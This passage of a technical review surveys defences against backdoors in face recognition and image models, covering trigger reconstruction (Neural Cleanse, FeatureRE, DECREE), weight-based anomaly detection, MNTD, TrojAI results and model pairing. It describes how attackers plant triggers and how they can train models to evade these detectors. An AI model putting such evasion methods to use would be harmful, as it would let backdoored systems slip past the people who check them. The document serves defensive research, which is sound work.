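Raj and colleagues attribute their false alarms to backdoors that nobody planted. A clean model can learn a shortcut from ordinary photos. If nearly all the training photos of one person show the same red hat, the model may associate the hat with that person, and could then misidentify other people wearing a red hat as that person.

Researchers have found such shortcuts in ordinary image models. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse recovering a pattern for the class "airplane" from a model in which nobody had poisoned that class. The pattern looked like a small aeroplane and worked almost perfectly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that natural backdoors are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones.

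Whether these alarms are false depends on what the defender wants to know. A border agency checking whether somebody can get through with a red hat should reject the model even if nobody planted the weakness. A customer who wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage needs to know whether somebody planted it, and a recovered pattern can't show that. The outlier test helps a little, because it compares each person with the others in the same model, but someone with an unusually strong natural shortcut will still stand out. *Pick your Poison* proposes calibrating the search to address this.

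Natural shortcuts can also lead a defender to accept a backdoored model. *Pick your Poison* also points out that the search can get stuck on a pattern that works moderately well and never reach the attacker's smaller one. The defender then sees only a pattern of normal size.

### Searching in feature space

Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed mask and pattern, so it isn't suited to photo filters and other triggers that change with the picture. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, a detector that looks inside the network for what such triggers have in common.

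Suppose a late layer of a model has four neurons. With the trigger present, one person's photo gives the values (2, 7, 9, 5) and another's gives (6, 1, 9, 5). Only the first two values change with the face. If the model outputs the victim's name whenever the last two values are 9 and 5, it does so regardless of how the pixels produced them. All points with these two values fixed lie on a flat surface, which the paper calls a hyperplane.

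FeatureRE splits the model at its last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. It trains a small second network to alter the images and also searches for a mask over the neurons. The combination has to meet four conditions:

- When the selected neurons take their triggered values, the rest of the model outputs the victim's name.
- The altered image stays close to the original.
- The selected neurons have nearly the same values for all altered images.
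- The mask covers no more than about 5% of the neurons.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the selected values produce the victim's name more than 80% of the time. The defender needs white-box access and, in these tests, ten clean images per class.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared it with several earlier methods, including DeepInspect, on CIFAR-10, the dataset of small pictures in ten classes. For each type of trigger they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%:

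| Trigger | DeepInspect | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed patch** | 95% | 98% |
| **Photo filter** | 60% | 93% |
| **Slight warping of the picture** | 73% | 93% |
| **Different pattern for each picture** | 55% | 95% |

DeepInspect does about as well as FeatureRE on patch triggers, but it is close to guessing on triggers that differ between pictures, where it found only 4 of the 20 backdoored models. A defender who expects filters or make-up to be used as triggers has good reason to prefer FeatureRE.

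An attacker who controls the training can make trigger recovery less reliable by making the trigger's effect depend on the rest of the picture. Against this attack, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The change also reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 94% and the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94% to 87%, a drop that a customer might notice.

In a one-to-one backdoor, the trigger's effect must depend on the face, which conflicts with FeatureRE's main assumption. The closest test used a backdoor that shifted every class to the next one, so the result depended on the image's content. FeatureRE detected nine of ten such models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. It can search each pair of classes separately, which is feasible with ten classes but not with thousands of people. It also needs a list of identities to test as targets, and Wang, Mei and colleagues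 didn't test it on faces.

### Searching without names

For an all-to-one backdoor, the defender can also search for a small pattern that makes the model's outputs similar for different people, without first identifying the victim. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes an earlier method that applied this idea to models with a fixed list of classes. The method searched for one pattern that made the probabilities similar for all images, so the computation didn't increase with the number of classes.

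*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to embeddings with a detector called DECREE. An encoder is a network that turns an image into an embedding, which users can build on for their own purposes.

An initial test ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on top of one backdoored encoder. The attacker's target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor when the classifier's list of classes contained digits, with an anomaly index of 2.18. It missed the backdoor when the list contained traffic signs (1.49) or animals and vehicles (1.23). Although the test covered only one encoder, it casts doubt on the earlier suggestion of checking a face model with a list of volunteers, because the search may well find nothing if the victim isn't on the list.

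DECREE instead solves this problem:

minimise |m|, so that the average of cos(E(x′ᵢ), E(x′ⱼ)) is above 0.99

Here E is the encoder, x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ are two images with the same pattern added, and the average is over all pairs in a batch of images. DECREE looks for the smallest pattern that makes the encoder produce almost identical outputs for different images. In one example, adding the attacker's trigger to ordinary pictures raised their average similarity from 0.22 to only 0.29 in a clean encoder, but from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

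The score is the size of the recovered pattern divided by the largest possible size, and DECREE flags any encoder that scores below 0.1. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a pattern of size 114 scores 114 / 3,072 = 0.037. DECREE doesn't need an outlier test because there is only one pattern to judge.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, some of them based on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. DECREE missed 3 of the backdoored encoders (0.9%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the clean ones (1.8%). In all three misses, the attacker had used captions as the target instead of a picture.

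DECREE took 15–20 seconds to check a small encoder. It doesn't need the original training data, and in one test 50 pictures worked about as well as 1,000. Its speed, small data needs and low error rates make it the most promising of these searches for use on open-set models.

It has clear limits, though. The researchers assumed a fixed patch that works on almost any image, and DECREE missed an attack whose trigger spread across the whole picture. They also trained encoders to avoid detection by penalising similar embeddings for triggered images. These are averages over ten encoders for each setting:

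| Weight of the penalty | Attack success rate | DECREE score (backdoor if below 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| **0.5** | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| **1** | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| **2** | 31.0% | 0.276 |

The attacker could avoid detection only by accepting a much less reliable backdoor. But a 70% success rate may be enough for an impostor who can try three times at a gate.

### Would this work on face embeddings?

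Feng and colleagues did not test their method on face encoders. In principle, it should work there for an all-to-one backdoor with a small patch, because the trigger moves everyone's embedding towards the victim's. The test's two numbers, 0.99 and 0.1, would probably have to change.

A face recognition system can accept somebody at a similarity well below 0.99, so a search that requires 0.99 may need a much larger pattern than the attacker's. Suppose a trigger gives everyone a similarity of 0.75 to the victim, which just meets the distance threshold of 0.25 from the first section. The system would accept everyone wearing it as the victim. But if the remaining parts of their embeddings point in unrelated directions, two people wearing the trigger have a similarity to each other of only about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

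The threshold of 0.1 might not suit faces either. The photos are aligned, so a single patch can cover the eyes in all of them and make even a clean model produce more similar outputs for different people. Clean face models may therefore get lower scores than the encoders in these tests, and a defender would need to measure several face models known to be clean before choosing a threshold.

A well-made one-to-one backdoor is harder to find with this search. A batch of 128 photos of different people contains 8,128 pairs. If one photo shows the impostor, the trigger can change only the 127 pairs that include that photo, and even those similarities stay low unless the victim is also in the batch. The average similarity therefore barely changes, which gives the search no useful signal. A crude one-to-one backdoor may be easier to find, because when Tang and colleagues trained without cover images,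 the trigger also worked on more than half of the other images.

The defender could instead take one person at a time and look for a small pattern that moves the embeddings of all their photos to the same distant place. That requires one search per possible impostor rather than one per pair. At 20 seconds per search, covering the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace would take about two and a half days, or longer with a large face network. But the defender would need photos of the impostor. The false alarm rate could also be high, because small patterns might move people's embeddings in clean models too.

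DECREE cannot detect the master-key backdoor, because the backdoor is in the layers that compare embeddings and the encoder is clean. The weight editing by Zehavi and colleagues changes the embeddings but uses no added pattern that a defender could recover. To find that backdoor, the defender has to examine the weights or compare the model's behaviour with that of another model.

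## Does a backdoored model differ measurably from clean ones?

A backdoored model can differ measurably from clean ones, but so far researchers have found the difference reliably only when they made the clean and backdoored models in much the same way. A backdoor changes what a model does, so it must change some of the weights. But two clean models also have different weights, because training involves random choices such as the order of the photos. A defender therefore needs a group of clean reference models to learn how much difference is normal. Comparing models this way doesn't require searching for a trigger, so in principle it could find a one-to-one backdoor without a photo of the impostor.

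### Rebuilding the supplier's model

Suppliers often publish a model with its architecture and the name of the public dataset they trained it on. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) use this information to check the supplier's claims. The defender trains several networks on a clean copy of the dataset, then tests whether the supplier's network could plausibly have come from the same process.

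The defender has to decide which of the network's weights to examine. Unnervik took two face networks trained on clean photos, trained them further on data that included poisoned photos, and measured how much each weight changed. The largest changes were close to the output, which was a reason to start with the last layers. The evidence is weak, though, because he tested only one network of each type, and some of the change may come from the extra training rather than the poisoned photos.

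In FaceNet, the last linear layer turns 1,792 numbers into the 512 numbers of the embedding. Its weights form a table with 512 rows and 1,792 columns. The method has five steps:

1. Train several clean networks on the declared dataset.
2. Cut each network's table into columns, which gives 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers. Separately, cut it into rows, which gives 512 vectors of 1,792 numbers.
3. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. Keep enough directions to cover 95% of the variation and drop the rest.
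4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the shortened vectors. This describes where they usually lie as a set of overlapping clouds.
5. Calculate how likely the suspect network's vectors are under this description, and flag the network if the result is below a threshold.

The score in the last step is

score = Σⱼ log( Σᵢ ωᵢ · N(xⱼ; μᵢ, Cᵢ) )

Here xⱼ is one of the suspect's vectors, and ωᵢ is the share of vectors that belong to cloud i. The bell curve N, with centre μᵢ and spread Cᵢ, describes that cloud.

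Suppose each vector is a single number, and the clean networks always have one vector near 0.2 and another near 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect network with the values 0.20 and 0.80 fits perfectly. A suspect with 0.20 and 0.95 is about 90 times less likely, because its second vector lies three standard deviations from the nearest centre.

The defender needs white-box access, the clean training data and enough computing power to train the reference networks, but doesn't need backdoored examples or a guess about the trigger's size, shape or position.

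### A perfect score on 34 networks

Unnervik and Marcel trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored FaceNets on CASIA-WebFace. Each backdoor was one-to-one, with a randomly chosen impostor and victim. The trigger varied across half of the backdoored networks, and its position varied across the other half. They fitted the mixture to 18 clean networks and tested it on the other 12 clean networks and all 22 backdoored ones.

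The reported measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen clean model scores better than a randomly chosen backdoored one. An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pairing each of the 12 clean models with each of the 22 backdoored ones gives 264 pairs. The clean model scored better in every pair, so the AUC was 1.0 for both the columns and the rows.

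A detector that guessed would rank all 34 networks correctly about once in 550 million attempts, so luck can't explain this result. But the networks were very similar. They all started from the same pretrained weights, and the researchers retrained only the last linear layer and a small layer that rescales its output. The backdoor therefore had to be in the part of the network that the detector examined.

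The fitted mixture also shows how similar the clean networks were. Of the sizes the researchers tried, the best fit had 1,792 clouds for the columns and 512 for the rows, one per vector. Each vector apparently had a distinct position that was consistent across clean networks, so even a small displacement would stand out.

The backdoored and clean networks may also differ in how their training loss was weighted. The loss for the backdoored networks gave extra weight to the impostor and the victim. A clean network has neither, and the paper doesn't say whether the clean networks were trained with similar weighting. If they weren't, the detector may partly have picked up the weighting instead of the backdoor.

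### With more layers free to change

In his thesis, Unnervik repeated the experiment under harder conditions. He trained with ArcFace, the margin loss described earlier, and let the last convolutional layer and the classification layer change as well. He trained 193 clean networks and used 135 of them to fit the mixtures and 58 for testing. Of 60 backdoored networks, only 18 passed his 80% criteria, and he used all of these for testing. He examined each layer separately:

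| Layer | One vector for each | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **Last convolutional layer** | Filter | 0.78 |
| **Last linear layer** | Input number | 0.55 |
| **Last linear layer** | Number in the embedding | 0.57 |
| **Classification layer** | Number in the embedding | 0.63 |
| **Classification layer** | Person | 0.45 |

The last linear layer, which had given a perfect result, was now little better than chance. The convolutional layer did best, but a clean network would still score worse than a backdoored one in about one in five pairs. A defender also wouldn't know in advance which layer to trust. We can conclude little from the 0.45, because the fit was still improving at 2,048 clouds, the most Unnervik's servers could handle. He thinks this layer might need around 10,000.

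Unnervik believes that a backdoor's traces spread through the network when more layers can change, so each layer contains only a small part of the difference.

His measurements also fit the explanation that the clean networks had become less alike. In the first test, 76 directions covered 95% of the variation in the columns of the last linear layer. In the second, covering the same share took 471 of a possible 512. The best number of clouds fell from 1,792 to 256 for the columns and from 512 to 16 for the rows. A displaced vector is much harder to notice when the clean ones are this widely scattered.

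Both explanations may be true. The follow-up changed the loss and the number of trainable layers at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Unnervik also wonders whether principal component analysis removes the evidence, since the analysis keeps the directions in which the clean networks vary most, and a backdoor might show up in one where they hardly vary.

The first test was therefore both too small and too narrow. Its 34 networks were enough to rule out chance, but they all had the same architecture, starting point and training method.

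### Learning from a model's answers

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes MNTD, a detector that compares models' outputs instead of their weights. The defender trains many small-scale shadow models for the same task as the suspect, some clean and some with backdoors. The defender gives every shadow model the same queries and joins each model's answers into one list of numbers. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell the lists of clean models from those of backdoored ones. To check a suspect, the defender gives it the same queries and passes its answers to the meta-classifier.

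If a model has ten classes and is given ten queries, it returns ten probabilities per query, so the meta-classifier receives 100 numbers per model. It checks these numbers for patterns common in backdoored models, even if none of the queries contains the trigger.

The MNTD researchers found that learning from clean models alone, as Unnervik and Marcel later did, worked in some cases but not in others. The defender can also train on backdoored shadow models, but doesn't know which attack they should imitate. The researchers therefore used "jumbo learning", which draws attack settings at random from a wide range to train varied backdoored models. They report that the meta-classifier also detected kinds of attack outside this range.

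The defender needs full control of the shadow models but only black-box access to the suspect, so this method could suit a customer who rents face recognition as an online service. It would need changes for open-set models, though, because two clean networks trained separately can give completely different 512-number embeddings for the same photo. A meta-classifier could instead use the pairwise similarities between the queries' embeddings, which are comparable across models. Ten queries would give 45 similarities.

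MNTD, like other tests that feed images to a model, would probably miss a well-made one-to-one backdoor unless the queries included the impostor's face. A weight detector doesn't have this particular problem, since a backdoored model's weights must differ from a clean model's even when all its outputs on the queries are normal.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest tests of such detectors come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In each round, the US standards institute NIST gave research teams models labelled clean or backdoored to learn from, then tested their detectors on models it had kept secret.

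One team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight, and trained a classifier on them. These are its AUCs in seven rounds:

| Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|
| **Malware detection (three rounds)** | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| **Reinforcement learning (two rounds)** | 0.99, 0.95 |
| **Language processing** | 0.95 |
| **Object detection in images** | 0.75 |

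Backdoored models often differ measurably from clean ones, and fairly crude statistics can be enough to show it. But the results vary even between rounds on the same task. One simple method, which feeds a model's weights into a linear classifier, reached an AUC of 0.99 on image recognition and 0.96 in one object detection round. In another object detection round it scored 0.52, while the best competing detector scored 0.93.

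Experiments with this linear classifier also help to explain the results on face networks. A network's neurons have no natural order. If you swap two neurons along with all their connections, the network does exactly the same thing, but its weights are in different places. Networks trained from different random starts are therefore scrambled relative to each other. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them:

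| Models | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| **Small pictures (CIFAR-10)** | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| **Traffic signs** | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| **Street scenes, ResNet** | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Street scenes, vision transformer** | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights helped when models were trained from random initializations but hurt when they started from pretrained weights, which already lined up across models, because sorting discarded their positions.

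Unnervik and Marcel's networks also started from the same pretrained weights, which probably contributed to the method's perfect score. The method's vectors solve only part of the ordering problem. Reading a table by columns makes the order of the columns irrelevant, but the numbers inside each column still follow the order of the rows. Neither experiment used face networks trained from separate random starts, and the method might flag every such network as unusual.

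### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

A customer needs a detector that works on attacks missing from its training examples. In a small test on pictures of clothing, the linear classifier worked on such attacks, with AUCs of up to 0.99 when one trigger was used in training and the other in testing (a checkerboard and a watermark).

The competition rounds were less encouraging. NIST tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round, and some also worked on the second, but none worked well on the fourth. The team's later detectors worked better across rounds. Another team's detectors did well on the fourth round but not on the two earlier ones. These comparisons included several kinds of detectors, so the results don't reflect weight analysis alone.

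Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well across different architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to other details, including the trigger, the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. A customer may learn a model's architecture from its documentation, but suppliers don't always publish the learning rate.

The attacker can also settle for a less reliable backdoor. In tests on models that answer questions about a text, this lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. In a test on only 12 large language models, detectors with perfect scores against reliable backdoors did much worse against less reliable ones, and in the worst case were close to guessing.

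Weight analysis also became less effective as the models grew. A large network has many weights that its main task hardly needs, so an attacker can spread a backdoor over them in small changes. The programme's report calls trigger reconstruction arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models. It suggests using weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger reconstruction to confirm the result, since a suspicious score alone doesn't show what the backdoor does. With a one-to-one backdoor, weight analysis would often flag the model but trigger reconstruction would then find nothing, leaving the customer with an unexplained alarm.

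The report's summary of areas covered doesn't include face recognition, and it lists audio and speech among the gaps. The report's results are good evidence about weight analysis in general but only indirect evidence about biometric models.

### Checks that need no reference models

Some weight checks compare parts of a single model with each other. One TrojAI team added up the weights that lead to each class in the final layer. With an all-to-one backdoor, the model has to assign any face with the trigger to the victim's class, as well as the victim's own face. That class's total therefore tends to be unusually large, and an outlier test can detect it.

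This check takes almost no computing time, but it needs the classification layer, which open-set models usually lack. It also assumes that the numbers entering that layer are never negative, which isn't true of most face embeddings. A one-to-one backdoor only has to make the victim's class accept one extra face, so that class's total may look normal.

The basic form of Zehavi and colleagues' weight editing should be easier to find. It flattens the embedding space along one direction, which reduces the rank of FaceNet's last linear layer (the number of independent rows in its weight matrix) from 512 to 511. Matrix rank is one of the statistics that TrojAI teams used, and a computer can calculate it in moments. The disguised variant of the edit would require a different check.

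### The cost in training runs

NIST needed 5 to 10 hours on one A100, a powerful graphics card, to train one of its simpler image models. Here is what the reference models would cost at that rate:

| Reference models | Hours on one card | Days on one card |
|---|---|---|
| **18 clean** (first FaceNet test) | 90–180 | 4–8 |
| **193 clean** (follow-up) | 965–1,930 | 40–80 |
| **288 clean and backdoored** (a TrojAI image recognition round) | 1,440–2,880 | 60–120 |

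The figures in the first two rows may be too high, because Unnervik retrained only some of the layers. But a defender checking a network trained from scratch would have to train the reference networks from scratch too, and a modern face dataset can be much larger than CASIA-WebFace.

Setting the threshold requires additional clean networks. To check whether a detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, the defender needs at least 100 clean networks that the detector hasn't seen. With the 58 in the follow-up, a single false alarm would put the rate at 1.7%.

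By comparison, Neural Cleanse searched all 1,283 names in 5.2 hours. The reference networks are worth training mainly when a defender can reuse them. A public laboratory could train one set for a popular architecture and dataset, then check every model said to be built from them. In most TrojAI rounds, the statistical method checked all the test models in less than an hour. A customer with one unusual model, however, would have to train the whole set to get a single answer.

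### When the declared training data is wrong

Suppose the supplier truthfully says they used CASIA-WebFace but hides the fact that they added poisoned photos. Unnervik and Marcel's method was made for this case, because only the supplier's network, and not the reference networks, was trained on the poisoned photos.

Suppose an honest supplier also added a few thousand clean photos of their own and forgot to mention them. All 1,792 vectors might shift slightly. If each became 1% less likely, the whole network would become about 66 million times less likely, while the badly displaced vector in the earlier example made it only 90 times less likely. The detector would probably raise an alarm. The alarm would correctly show that the network didn't come from the declared process, but not that it has a backdoor.

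The opposite mistake happens when the poison is already in the public dataset. The defender trains the reference networks on the same poisoned photos the supplier used, so those networks learn the backdoor too, and the supplier's network looks normal by comparison. Retraining on the declared data can reveal a dishonest supplier, but it can't reveal a dishonest dataset publisher unless the defender has an independent reason to believe the data is clean.

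If the supplier doesn't name a dataset or won't share it, the defender can't build the reference networks. Unnervik accepts that his method may then be unsuitable. He suggests trying a different dataset for the same task, but he hasn't tested this. The results above suggest that the clean networks would then differ from the suspect network for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

TrojAI teams also worked on cases with very few reference models. In one of their most successful methods for these cases, the defender creates reference models by training several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model's outputs, then tests statistically how far they differ from it. Discrepancies appear between a backdoored model and its students, probably because the students learn its ordinary behaviour from data that doesn't contain the trigger. Face embeddings would be a natural target for the students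 to imitate, though a one-to-one backdoor might produce only a small discrepancy.

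## What does comparing two models reveal?

Comparing two models' outputs on the same photo can detect when somebody uses a backdoor, and it gives the operator a photo of the face and the trigger. It can't show which model has the backdoor, and it fails if both have the same one. In the published experiments, the method missed an average of 22% of triggered photos at a setting that wrongly stops 1% of honest users.

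Unnervik and colleagues call this method model pairing. Because a backdoor enters through the supply chain, they suggest getting two face recognition models from different suppliers. Both models process every live photo, and the system raises an alarm if their embeddings don't match. A trigger planted in one model should have little effect on the other. As with other run-time checks, the defender doesn't need to search for the trigger. Model pairing is also one of the few methods that could catch a one-to-one backdoor in an open-set model.

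### Why the embeddings of two models are comparable

Face recognition depends only on the angles between embeddings. Rotating all of a model's embeddings together changes none of these angles and therefore none of the matches, so training does not favor one orientation over another. Two models may arrange the same faces in nearly the same way but in different orientations, which is why you can't compare their embeddings number by number. A linear map, which multiplies an embedding by a fixed table of numbers, can undo the rotation.

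This argument doesn't guarantee that two models learn the same arrangement, so researchers had to test it. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, found that linear maps largely preserved accuracy between four face recognition networks. A larger test followed a year later. For this, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, downloaded ten face models that differed in architecture, training data or loss function. They fitted a map for each of the 90 ordered pairs, using 11,856 photos from a dataset that none of the models had trained on. They then used other photos from this dataset to compare mapped embeddings from one model with ordinary embeddings from another. These are the average results at a false match rate of 1%:

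| Embeddings compared | False non-match rate |
|---|---|
| **Both from the same model** | 4% |
| **From two models, with a linear map** | 5% |
| **From two models, with a rotation only** | 9% |

Mapping between models reduces accuracy surprisingly little, and a rotation alone preserves most of the accuracy. For many pairs of models, a rotation fitted on 256 photos worked almost as well as one fitted on all 11,856.

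Some pairs mapped badly, though. One of the most accurate models, which had trained on a random tenth of its identities at a time, was a poor match for three of the weaker ones. In general, the weaker model in a pair limited how well the two worked together. The averages also come from a fairly loose false match rate, and the weaker models did worse at a stricter one.

### The translator

Unnervik and colleagues call one model the reference model and the other the probe model. Either can play either role. A translator converts the probe model's embedding e_prb into the reference model's space:

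e_trs = W e_prb + c

W is a table with 512 rows and 512 columns, and c is a list of 512 numbers. Together they contain 262,656 numbers to learn, compared with about 24 million in FaceNet. If the two models' embeddings have different lengths, W is rectangular instead of square.

Training adjusts W and c to reduce the loss

loss = −(e_trs · e_ref) / (‖e_trs‖ ‖e_ref‖)

where e_ref is the reference model's embedding of the same photo. This is the cosine similarity with a minus sign, so a lower loss means a closer match. The translator needs no names, because it only has to learn which pairs of embeddings come from the same photo. Unnervik and colleagues used FFHQ, a collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces. The translator stopped improving after about 13,000 of them, which took seconds on one consumer graphics card. The defender needs only black-box access to both models.

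There is also a way to calculate the map without training, if you restrict it to a rotation. Scale every embedding to length 1. Put the probe model's embeddings of the photos in the rows of a table A, and the reference model's embeddings of the same photos in the rows of a table B. Then compute

AᵀB = U Σ Vᵀ and R = U D Vᵀ

The first step, singular value decomposition, splits AᵀB into two turns, U and Vᵀ, and a stretch, Σ. The second step keeps the turns and replaces the stretch with D, which has ones on its diagonal, except that the last entry is −1 if the result would otherwise be a mirror image. Multiplying a row of A by R translates that embedding, and Rᵀ translates in the other direction. Unnervik and colleagues describe this calculation but used the trained translator in their experiments. Judging by the 5% and 9% in the table above, the trained translator was probably the better choice.

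### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The reference model is clean, and the probe model has the backdoor that turns Bruce Lee with a checkerboard into Rowan Atkinson. The translator has learned to turn the probe model's arrows clockwise by 90°, which changes (x, y) into (y, −x). Here are invented embeddings for three photos:

| Photo | Reference model | Probe model | After translation | Similarity |
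|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lee** | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 |
| **Atkinson** | (0, 1) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 |
| **Lee with the checkerboard** | (1, 0) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 |

The last column gives the similarity between the translated embedding and the reference model's embedding. It is high for the two ordinary photos. The checkerboard doesn't affect the clean model, but it moves the probe model's embedding to where Atkinson's is, which lowers the similarity to 0.28. A system with an alarm threshold of 0.7 would stop Lee and let both ordinary photos through.

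The translator is essential here. Without it, the ordinary photo of Lee would have a similarity of 0.28 as well, and so would Atkinson's.

The translator also can't learn to hide the backdoor. Its only input is the probe model's embedding, which is the same for Atkinson as for Lee with the checkerboard. Any translator that turned this embedding back into Lee's would also produce Lee's embedding for the real Atkinson.

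### Twenty-nine backdoored models

Unnervik and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf model from the InsightFace project and several FaceNets that they had trained on CASIA-WebFace. They understand that the InsightFace model was trained on 42 million photos of 600,000 people. The FaceNets included the models with successful one-to-one backdoors from their training experiment, 23 with the large checkerboard and six with the small square in the centre of the face. Unnervik mentions only one clean FaceNet and one InsightFace model in the instructions published with the code, so every pair with a clean model used one of these two.

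For each pair, the researchers chose alarm thresholds that would flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean FFHQ photos. They then tested photos of the impostor with the trigger. These are the miss rates:

| Reference model | Probe model | Large trigger: 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Small trigger: 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored FaceNet** | Clean FaceNet | 14.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
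| **Clean FaceNet** | Backdoored FaceNet | 43.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| **Backdoored FaceNet** | Backdoored FaceNet | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| **Backdoored FaceNet** | InsightFace | 75.6% | 36.6% | 1.9% | 80.0% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| **InsightFace** | Backdoored FaceNet | 91.3% | 49.3% | 12.8% | 77.2% | 32.4% | 6.6% |

The method detects triggered photos, but the share it misses depends heavily on which two models are compared. At the 1% setting, it missed between 0.6% and 13.2% of triggered photos when a clean FaceNet was paired with a backdoored one, and between 32.4% and 49.3% when a backdoored FaceNet was paired with InsightFace.

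This matters because only the pairs with InsightFace resemble the proposal to buy from two suppliers. The FaceNets shared an architecture and a training set, so they probably agree with each other more closely on ordinary photos, which would make a smaller disagreement easier to notice.

The results with InsightFace might improve with better models, because the weaker model limits a pair of models and FaceNet's accuracy was only about 86% even without a backdoor. In McNeely-White and colleagues' comparison of ten models at a false match rate of one in 10,000, the weakest was trained on CASIA-WebFace and failed to match 30% of genuine pairs, while the best failed to match 2.6%. Nobody appears to have measured miss rates for a pair of strong modern models.

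### At a gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day

The three settings translate into daily alarms as follows. The averages give each row and trigger in the table above equal weight:

| False alarm rate | Honest travellers stopped per day | Range of miss rates | Average miss rate | Average with InsightFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 10 | 14.5–91.3% | 58.6% | 81.0% |
| **1%** | 100 | 0.6–49.3% | 22.1% | 37.9% |
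| **5%** | 500 | 0–12.8% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The alarm is of little use at its strictest setting because an impostor would usually get through. The loosest setting would catch most impostors but also stop one in twenty honest travellers.

Suppose one impostor a month uses the backdoor. At the 1% setting, the gate would raise about 3,000 false alarms a month and catch the impostor about 78% of the time, so roughly one alarm in 3,900 would be real. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the gate sends the traveller to an officer who compares their face with the passport, 100 extra checks a day may be manageable at a large airport. The backdoor doesn't affect the officer, who would see that Lee isn't Atkinson. If the gate just prompts the traveller to try again, an impostor gets another chance to pass undetected.

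A border gate could also use two models without a translator, by having each compare the live face with the passport photo and opening only if both found a match. A backdoored model would accept Lee as Atkinson, but a clean one would reject him about as reliably as it rejects any stranger. The gate would turn away more honest travellers, because either model could fail to recognise them. Unnervik and colleagues didn't compare their method with this simpler rule. Model pairing has an advantage where the system has kept only one model's embeddings and not the enrolment photos, because under the simpler rule the second model would have nothing to compare the live face with.

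### What else makes two models disagree

Two clean models can also disagree about a triggered photo. At the 5% setting, pairs with no backdoor flagged 13–31% of the triggered photos, so some of the alarms in the main experiment may have been unrelated to the backdoor.

This problem is much smaller at the 1% setting. The clean pairs flagged 0–4% of triggered photos, while pairs of InsightFace and a backdoored FaceNet flagged 51–68%. Both used the same triggers, so the backdoor must account for most of the difference. The results at 1% are therefore better evidence that the method works than the more impressive ones at 5%.

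The extra alarms may occur because the trigger hides part of the face. Another possible reason is that the thresholds came from FFHQ, but the triggered photos came from CASIA-WebFace. If CASIA-WebFace photos are harder to recognise, two clean models may disagree about them more often even without a trigger. Testing photos of the same people without the trigger would separate the two explanations. The published code calculates scores for clean CASIA-WebFace photos, but the paper reports no false alarm rates for them.

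A study of ten face recognition models shows how much image quality can matter. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, searched databases of police photos and checked whether the models returned the same person as the best match. None of the models had a planted backdoor. These are the results for two models at a time, when the person was in the database:

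| Quality of the search photo | Searches in which both models returned the same person |
|---|---|
| **Original** | Practically 100% |
| **Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels** | 89–97% |
| **Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels** | 52–69% |

These models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their starting weights. Models from separate suppliers could disagree even more. The study compared names instead of embeddings, so its percentages don't apply to model pairing, but the same risk does. A threshold that flags 1% of sharp studio-quality photos could flag many more travellers in poor light. Operators should therefore choose the threshold using photos from their own cameras.

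The backdoor can also damage how the model represents the impostor. When Unnervik and colleagues plotted the embeddings from one pair, the backdoored FaceNet and InsightFace already differed somewhat on the impostor's photos without the trigger. Such a pair might stop the impostor even when the trigger is absent. That could help the defender, but the detection would then depend partly on a flaw in the attack that a more careful attacker might avoid.

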